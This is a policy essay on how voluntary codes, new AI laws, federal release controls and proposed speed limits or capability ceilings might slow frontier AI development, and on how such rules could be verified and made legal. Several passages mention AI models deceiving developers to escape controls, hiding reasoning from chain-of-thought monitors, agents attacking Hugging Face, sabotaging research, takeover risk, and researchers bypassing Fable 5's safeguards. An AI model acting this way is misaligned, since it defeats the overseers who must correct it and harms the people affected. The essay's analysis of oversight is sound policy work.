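Other industries have tried voluntary rules for much longer. American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, after public opinion of them collapsed. Members of the industry's trade association had to adopt more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents and relations with local communities. The practices included "ongoing reduction" of waste, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress every year. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

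King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, could test the results because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. They followed 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each factory with others of its size and type:

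relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

Companies that joined were already dirtier than similar companies. They also improved more slowly afterwards, but this difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that membership did not speed up improvement, and weaker evidence that membership slowed it down. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a company could truthfully advertise both its membership and its progress even though membership had little to do with that progress.

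King and Lenox think some companies joined for protection. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike, and after an accident a company could point out that it had followed the accepted code. Barnett and King later found that the programme reduced the damage that one member's troubles caused to the wider industry. A voluntary code can therefore calm the public before it changes what companies do. The same could happen with an AI accord, because outsiders can measure a factory's emissions far more easily than a developer's safety work.

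The chemical industry then strengthened its code. In 2002 it added a mandatory security programme with third-party checks, a Responsible Care executive told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King reports in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that later research found participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced their toxic waste. This improvement fits the idea that a lack of outside checks had weakened the code, although many other things also changed in those years.

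### Why nuclear operators policed one another

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American utilities founded after the Three Mile Island accident, also began as an industry club, but its inspectors did not rely on persuasion alone. King and Lenox note that the institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The best-known failure was at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had privately criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator discovered that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. With the plant shut, the institute's president sent a scathing assessment to the owner's board of directors, and this helped to bring about a change of management. The company's top executives soon left.

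Operators also had a financial stake in one another's safety, because federal law requires the owner of every American reactor to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The maximum contribution was $5 million per reactor at the time of Three Mile Island. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, and it is now about $158 million. Utilities insure one another against other losses through a mutual company that requires its members to belong to the institute, so an operator that ignored the institute's inspectors risked its insurance as well as its reputation.

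Shared liability gives companies a reason to report a careless rival. Suppose five AI developers had to split the cost of any disaster above $1 billion, and one of them took a shortcut with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. Each of the other four would face an expected loss of about $200 million and so have good reason to demand an inspection. Without such a rule, they might gain customers if the careless company were disgraced. The arrangement would be much less useful against a catastrophe that left nobody able to pay.

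The nuclear record does not isolate the effect of any of this, because the government also tightened its own rules after 1979. Most utilities were also local monopolies, so they could share safety methods and accept delays without losing customers. AI developers compete directly, which makes penalties more important for them. King and Lenox suggest that a voluntary code needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what its members are doing.

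### What the new laws require

Legislators have started to turn frontier AI norms into legal duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers, and a code of practice describes one accepted way to meet them.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
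|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | General-purpose models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models | Assess and reduce severe risks, keep a framework, document each model for regulators |
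| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

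A law can require incident reporting that a developer's own policies do not. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to report incidents to any outside body. SB 53 requires it to tell the state within 15 days if, for example, a model deceives its developers to escape their controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

The laws also give outsiders a reason to read frameworks closely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, Fortune reported. The group argued that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied the accusation and argued that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A state attorney general could now take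 such a dispute to court, whereas a year earlier only OpenAI's reputation would have been at stake.

Companies can still rewrite their promises. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not need permission. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary policy, to meet the California and EU rules. California could penalise the company for violating that framework, but the pause pledge was in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic replaced eight weeks after SB 53 took effect.

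California's definition of a frontier model is already a problem. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations to train than the threshold of 10²⁶, so they may fall outside the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more of them. California officials have to review the definition every year, but any fixed threshold will soon be out of date if better methods keep cutting the compute needed for training sixfold a year.

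For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million. A $1 million fine would hardly deter such a company from releasing a profitable model early, but a public finding that it had broken the law might.

Developers can choose whether to sign the European code, but they must obey the AI Act either way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it has to show regulators in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. This arrangement avoids a weakness of Responsible Care, because a company can't reduce its duties by staying out.

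American state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump's order of December 2025 directed officials to challenge state laws in court and to withhold part of about $21 billion in broadband money from states whose laws they considered onerous, though it did not cancel any laws itself. The Justice Department set up a task force in January, but it had not sued anyone by March, according to Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026). In June OpenAI proposed a compromise that the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as "reverse federalism". Congress would write the rules of California, New York and a similar Illinois bill into federal law and stop states from making their own. That would extend the duties to the whole country, but states could no longer strengthen them if they proved too weak.

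### Federal control over releases

Meanwhile, the federal government has gained more power over releases without a new law than any of these laws give the states. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement, which Just Security argued a president could not create without authority from Congress.

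Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way round the safeguards on Fable 5 and used it for hacking work that should have been blocked. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic objected that other available models could do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. A White House official said the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

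Access returned after 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It negotiated these terms in private, so they gave other developers no clear guidance.

On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order. The administration approved a wider launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the programme is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is liberal and often criticises Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

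Officials finished the framework in early August and decided to keep it private. They briefed some companies, but companies that weren't invited learned nothing of its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, that the public still did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

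This system has the strong sanction that Responsible Care lacked. A 19-day shutdown can cost a frontier developer far more than a $1 million fine, and the government has experts who can test models. But a company cannot reliably follow a rule it has not seen, and officials could treat two similar models differently without outsiders noticing. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could approve a favoured company's model and hold back a rival's. Anthropic has particular reason to worry because it was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department acted.

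Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would show developers what to train for and attackers what to look for. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government should review powerful models before release, but proposes publishing the threshold for testing while keeping the tests themselves secret. American export rules have worked this way for decades. Officials published the encryption key length that required a licence but kept their assessment methods classified. If they did the same for AI, developers could tell before finishing a model whether the government would want to examine it.

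## Can developers and governments slow the frontier on purpose?

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose one if developers did not agree quickly. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who founded xAI the same year. No developer paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks the obvious reason is that no company could be confident the others would stop too.

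In June 2026 Anthropic made an offer that took this problem into account, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and somebody would have to decide what would start and end the pause. A critic quoted by Scientific American did not expect even American rivals to agree, saying that "Elon Musk would never slow down". The magazine also noted that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares only days before the offer. Such an offer is weak evidence of restraint because the company does not have to slow down until its rivals accept, but those rivals do learn that they would not be pausing alone.

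The next month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, though they were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They argued that if AI models took over AI research, capabilities might improve faster than people could understand or control them, and that the world had no means of slowing every developer at once.

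Amodei signed, as did Jared Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They could agree on this more easily than on a pause, because someone who thinks that slowing down today would be a mistake can still want the option. The signatories did not have to agree on when to use it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

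The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that summer made the question more urgent. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had a shared set of safety standards. He also explained that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, but stressed that he did not think a great acceleration was the right choice for researchers collectively. Together, these views give him good reason to want rules that bind his own company.

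### Amodei's plan

Six days later Amodei proposed three steps, which he said developers and governments need not take strictly in order. The one companies can take alone is to admit embedded evaluators. These evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished model, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, and report incidents. An outsider who tests only the finished model can't see how the company trained it or whether staff followed their own rules.

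Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. Their record is mixed. JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by its London office in 2012. Dozens of federal examiners were stationed at the bank, but it had told them little about those trades. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty. Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

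Amodei next proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its controls on chip exports.

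In November Amodei described what an American law should contain. Developers would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and stop developers from passing certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. States could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law could still be liable for harm.

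Anthropic had been promoting a milder bill only weeks before. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft, leaked in October, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy employee soon said the company would revise that part. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the draft may have reflected what Anthropic thought Congress would pass. The essay's speed limit has no sponsor or bill text so far. Lobbying for such a limit would be better evidence of Anthropic's position than the essay.

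### What a waiting period would do

The speed limit is the most original part of the plan. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Companies could keep using AI in research, but people would have time to study each new model before it helped build the next.

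Suppose that a new model would make research *k* times as fast as the previous model did, and the company has to wait *w* days before using it. Work continues at the old speed during the wait, so the time lost is

delay = w × (1 − 1/k)

If the new model speeds up research by 20%, a 60-day wait delays progress by 10 days. If it doubles the speed, the same wait causes a 30-day delay. These delays add up across generations, so six generations that each brought a 20% speedup would arrive 60 days late. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when AI is sharply accelerating research, which is when people have the most reason to want one. Someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will amount to much can also accept the rule, because if they are right, it would cause little delay.

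Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of a 60 to 90 day wait using a computer model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In the model, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. They used the same model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

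All these delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Lifland also generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release many small upgrades and argue that none was significant. An agency could prevent this by comparing each upgrade with the last model that had completed its wait, rather than with the previous upgrade.

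### OpenAI's proposal for a ceiling

OpenAI's leaders want to limit how capable models become, while Amodei's waiting period limits how fast they improve. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross shared limits until they can understand and monitor AI much better. He would base those limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

A model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to every possible next one. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

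log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been giving its models. The company expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.69 would be equivalent to choosing between two.

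Perplexity reflects many capability gains that the compute thresholds in today's laws miss. Better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute, as Kaplan's figures for Anthropic show. But Pachocki acknowledges that models also become more capable by reasoning in writing, without any fall in perplexity, and Mowshowitz objects that a measure of pretraining alone leaves out at least half the picture. A company that had reached a limit on perplexity could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

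Companies also use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. An independent body could correct much of this by testing every model on the same secret texts and measuring error per character instead of per token. It would still have to decide which score was dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

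On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, broadened the idea. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If they are right, solving alignment would not by itself justify building a model of unlimited capability.

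They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI mainly does this by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Pachocki had warned in September that this method was becoming less reliable. Models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing anything down. They also mixed their reasoning with messages to people and other AI agents. Developers have to supervise those messages, and supervision during training can teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

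OpenAI's proposal is less developed than Amodei's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The limit can't stop anyone until developers agree on a number. If they did, it would be stricter than a waiting period, because a company that failed to improve its monitoring would have to stay below the limit however long it waited.

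### Four ways to slow American developers

The AI Futures Project had worked out more detailed rules in July, within about a week of the employees' statement. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options for the US government, all of which assume auditors with extensive access to the companies. The group called its proposals tentative.

| Option | What developers would have to do | Main weakness |
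|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | They could prepare training data in advance, and their researchers could keep looking for more efficient methods |
| Compute quotas | Use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | Safety research that companies must publish may be less useful |
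| Age limit | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month | The result depends on the assessors' judgement |

The pause is a stopgap that needs little preparation. Companies could still earn money from their existing models but could not train new ones.

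The quotas would leave only 5% of a company's compute for improving capabilities. Part of the 25% set aside for safety research would probably improve them too, because a lot of safety research also makes models more capable. Regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, so the AI Futures Project would instead make companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would avoid using their best secret methods in research they had to publish, so the findings might not apply to their most advanced models. The group would therefore start with about 5% for safety and raise the share once the arrangement worked. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data, since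 otherwise a friendly customer could do some of their research for them.

The age limit is a much stronger version of Amodei's waiting period. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks only about a fifth as long as the newest model can, compared with about 71% as long for a 60-day-old model. Under the age limit, the public would usually get a model before the developer's researchers could use it to build its successor, which would reverse the present order and give outsiders more warning. A new model would also have no chance to sabotage research or shape the next model to share its goals for its first nine months.

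A risk ceiling comes closest to the real aim. Independent assessors would estimate the chance of each company's work causing an irreversible catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. Companies could go faster whenever they showed that it was safe. Unlike a simple speed limit, a risk ceiling would also give them a reason to choose a safer method that used ten times as much compute, or to withdraw a model that had misbehaved.

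The numbers are alarming, however. In the group's example, going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes a year and a half and carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The ceiling might lower this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Suppose that three companies each run a 1% risk every month for 17 months, and that the risks are independent. The total is then

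1 − 0.99^(3 × 17) = 1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%

A single company at the same monthly limit would run a total risk of about 16%, so the total depends heavily on the number of companies. It also depends on the length of the period. If the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months and all three companies stayed at the limit, the total would rise to about 60%. Holding it at 40% would require each company to average less than 0.6% a month. A government that adopted this approach should therefore limit the combined risk over the whole period, not just each company's monthly risk.

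The AI Futures Project admits that even a 1% risk per month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for a much worse disaster. The group thinks that keeping the risk down to even 1% may be difficult, because the models would be changing so fast. Its estimates are also guesses, and assessors who disagreed by a factor of ten would have no past disasters to check their estimates against.

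In July the group considered a well-run risk ceiling ideal but recommended starting with simpler rules. By December Lifland was arguing for capping the compute that companies use for AI research, rather than relying on safety assessments for now. That seems sensible while the science is this immature, because auditors can measure compute but can only estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

The group was also divided in July about when strict limits should start. Everyone was confident they would be worthwhile once AI had fully automated coding, which members expected, by their median forecasts, between 2027 and 2030. Some thought strict limits would already do more good than harm, while others expected little benefit yet. All wanted to try moderate limits immediately, so that companies and officials would know how to apply stricter ones later.

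### What Anthropic has done so far

Anthropic has taken steps to slow down without waiting for a law. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using any frontier-advancing model to improve the capabilities of later models, with an exemption for safety research.

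The pretraining delay received most of the attention but probably slows capabilities the least. Lifland reports a forecast that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he and his colleagues think this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff could keep improving methods and training existing models, and whatever they learned would improve the postponed run. If the company instead kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid automation, the forecast is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by four weeks.

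Delaying pretraining for six weeks to work on security could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise, because no later safeguard could recall the new model's parameters if someone stole them. But Amodei's argument for pacing is that safety work needs time to catch up with capabilities, and Anthropic's own measures have provided very little of that time.

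Tech Trenches, a blog by a software engineer, doubts that the public learned much from the announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and only the company will decide when it is ready to begin. Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus in October that it had delayed the run by more than a month, and it listed the delay among the risks to investors. The blogger accepts that the delay was probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. He also observes that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and two more models in November, shortly before its shares began trading, so the products that earned money that autumn were not late.

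In October Amodei estimated that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of its several-month lead by holding back Mythos for four months. OpenAI also says that its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". These decisions show that developers can choose to slow down by weeks or months, but not that a company would keep waiting if a rival overtook it.

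### How would anyone check?

Some rules are much easier to check than others. An auditor can find out when a company finished training a model, and can compare the compute it claims to use for customers with its sales and network records. It is harder to tell what a model is being used for. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows safety research but not capability research, and an experiment on making a model follow instructions better could count as either. Anthropic itself decides which it is. Amodei has suggested that an evaluator could make that judgment, but, as Tech Trenches complains, he did not promise that anyone would log which jobs used the new model or publish the result.

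The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors, whistleblower protection and harsh penalties would be enough to enforce a slowdown within one country. A company that secretly trained a frontier model would need many employees to keep quiet, and any of them could report it. AI models could help auditors read the records. The company could then wipe the AI auditor's memory, which would protect its trade secrets better than trusting a human auditor not to reveal them.

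Checking on another country is harder because a government can hide data centres and punish whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project suggests installing devices that monitor traffic between chips and altering data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Governments would also have to watch for undeclared chips. Most of this equipment still needs development. Without it, a quick international pause might require each country to switch off most of its AI chips, which would be simple to verify but would also shut down services that people rely on. This is a good argument for the employees' July request, since a government that waits for an emergency before building the tools will have only crude measures available, such as a widespread shutdown.

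### Would an agreement be legal?

Developers who agreed among themselves to slow down might break American competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, whatever their justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead points out that a joint pause looks very much like such an agreement, because competing companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

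The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which outsiders test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each company decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, and much greater if they all sign a contract to pause. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor fall in between. The law therefore makes an effective pause especially awkward, because the promises, notifications and penalties it relies on would also be the evidence of an illegal agreement.

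Companies could argue that they were protecting the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers. The association had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court replied that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A judge might view the risk of catastrophic AI differently, but a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state prosecutors could sue even if federal officials approved. Informal encouragement from the White House would also offer little protection, because the Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that government officials had known about it and gone along.

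Competition law is therefore a bigger problem for OpenAI's proposal, under which developers would commit to common limits, than for Amodei's November plan, under which Congress would impose them, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could still issue guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept, and they have opened an inquiry into agreements among competitors. Felstead wants any exception to be narrow, because the industry is already concentrated and companies could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion.

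The chances of a law improved slightly in November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections and that some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee on AI. But President Trump opposes broad restrictions, and Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

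### Could a government abuse the power to slow AI?

A government that can halt any frontier model can also use that power against companies it dislikes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies with many lawyers to shape the rules and shut out newcomers. A recent case supports the worry about officials. In June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models while the company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

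Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block dangerous models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He still thinks giving the government this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the benefits of their own products against dangers to everyone else.

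The choice of rule can limit the scope for abuse. If every frontier developer has to reserve 70% of its compute for customers, an official can't easily apply the rule to one company and not another. A corrupt official could ignore a violation, but investigators could prove it by comparing the records. With a risk ceiling, an official could press the assessors to rate a disfavoured company as dangerous, and their bias would be hard to prove. Anthropic's leaked draft instead required a judge's approval, but its high threshold would have made it hard to act before a danger was imminent. A law could combine the two, with fixed limits that apply to everyone and a quick court review when the government wants to stop a particular model.

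### What if rivals carry on?

A law would bind every company in the United States, including any that refused to slow down voluntarily, but it would not bind China. The AI Futures Project estimated in July that American developers were about four to eight months ahead, and that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped and gave them nothing new to copy. On this estimate, the United States could slow down for some months and speed up again if China came close.

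Slowing down might even lengthen the American lead. American companies cannot yet reliably protect their models from theft by another government. If they rushed to build a superhuman model, Chinese spies might steal it almost immediately, and the lead would disappear. If they used a slowdown to improve security, they might keep the next model to themselves. This argument is plausible only if the companies spend the time on security and Chinese developers can't make the same progress independently.

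Lifland thinks researchers need many years to make the risk from superintelligence very small, far longer than any American lead. In December he recommended pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to persuade China that the United States was serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, he wanted the United States to resume research at the slowest pace that kept it ahead. Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, seems to believe that careful work and a modest slowdown can make the risks very small. The two therefore disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. His answer would show whether China is his main objection to a pause or one of several.

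An international agreement could last much longer than one country's pause, but it could also build up a larger overhang, which countries could use to race if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project's more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, tries to deter such a race with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose its AI chips. That threat might keep the agreement stable, as nuclear deterrence has so far prevented nuclear war, but a false alarm could do great harm.

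The United States and China have started with a much smaller step. Around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. If one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's computers, a quick call might persuade officials that the break-in was not deliberate. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and less than two months later they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. But a hotline is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.
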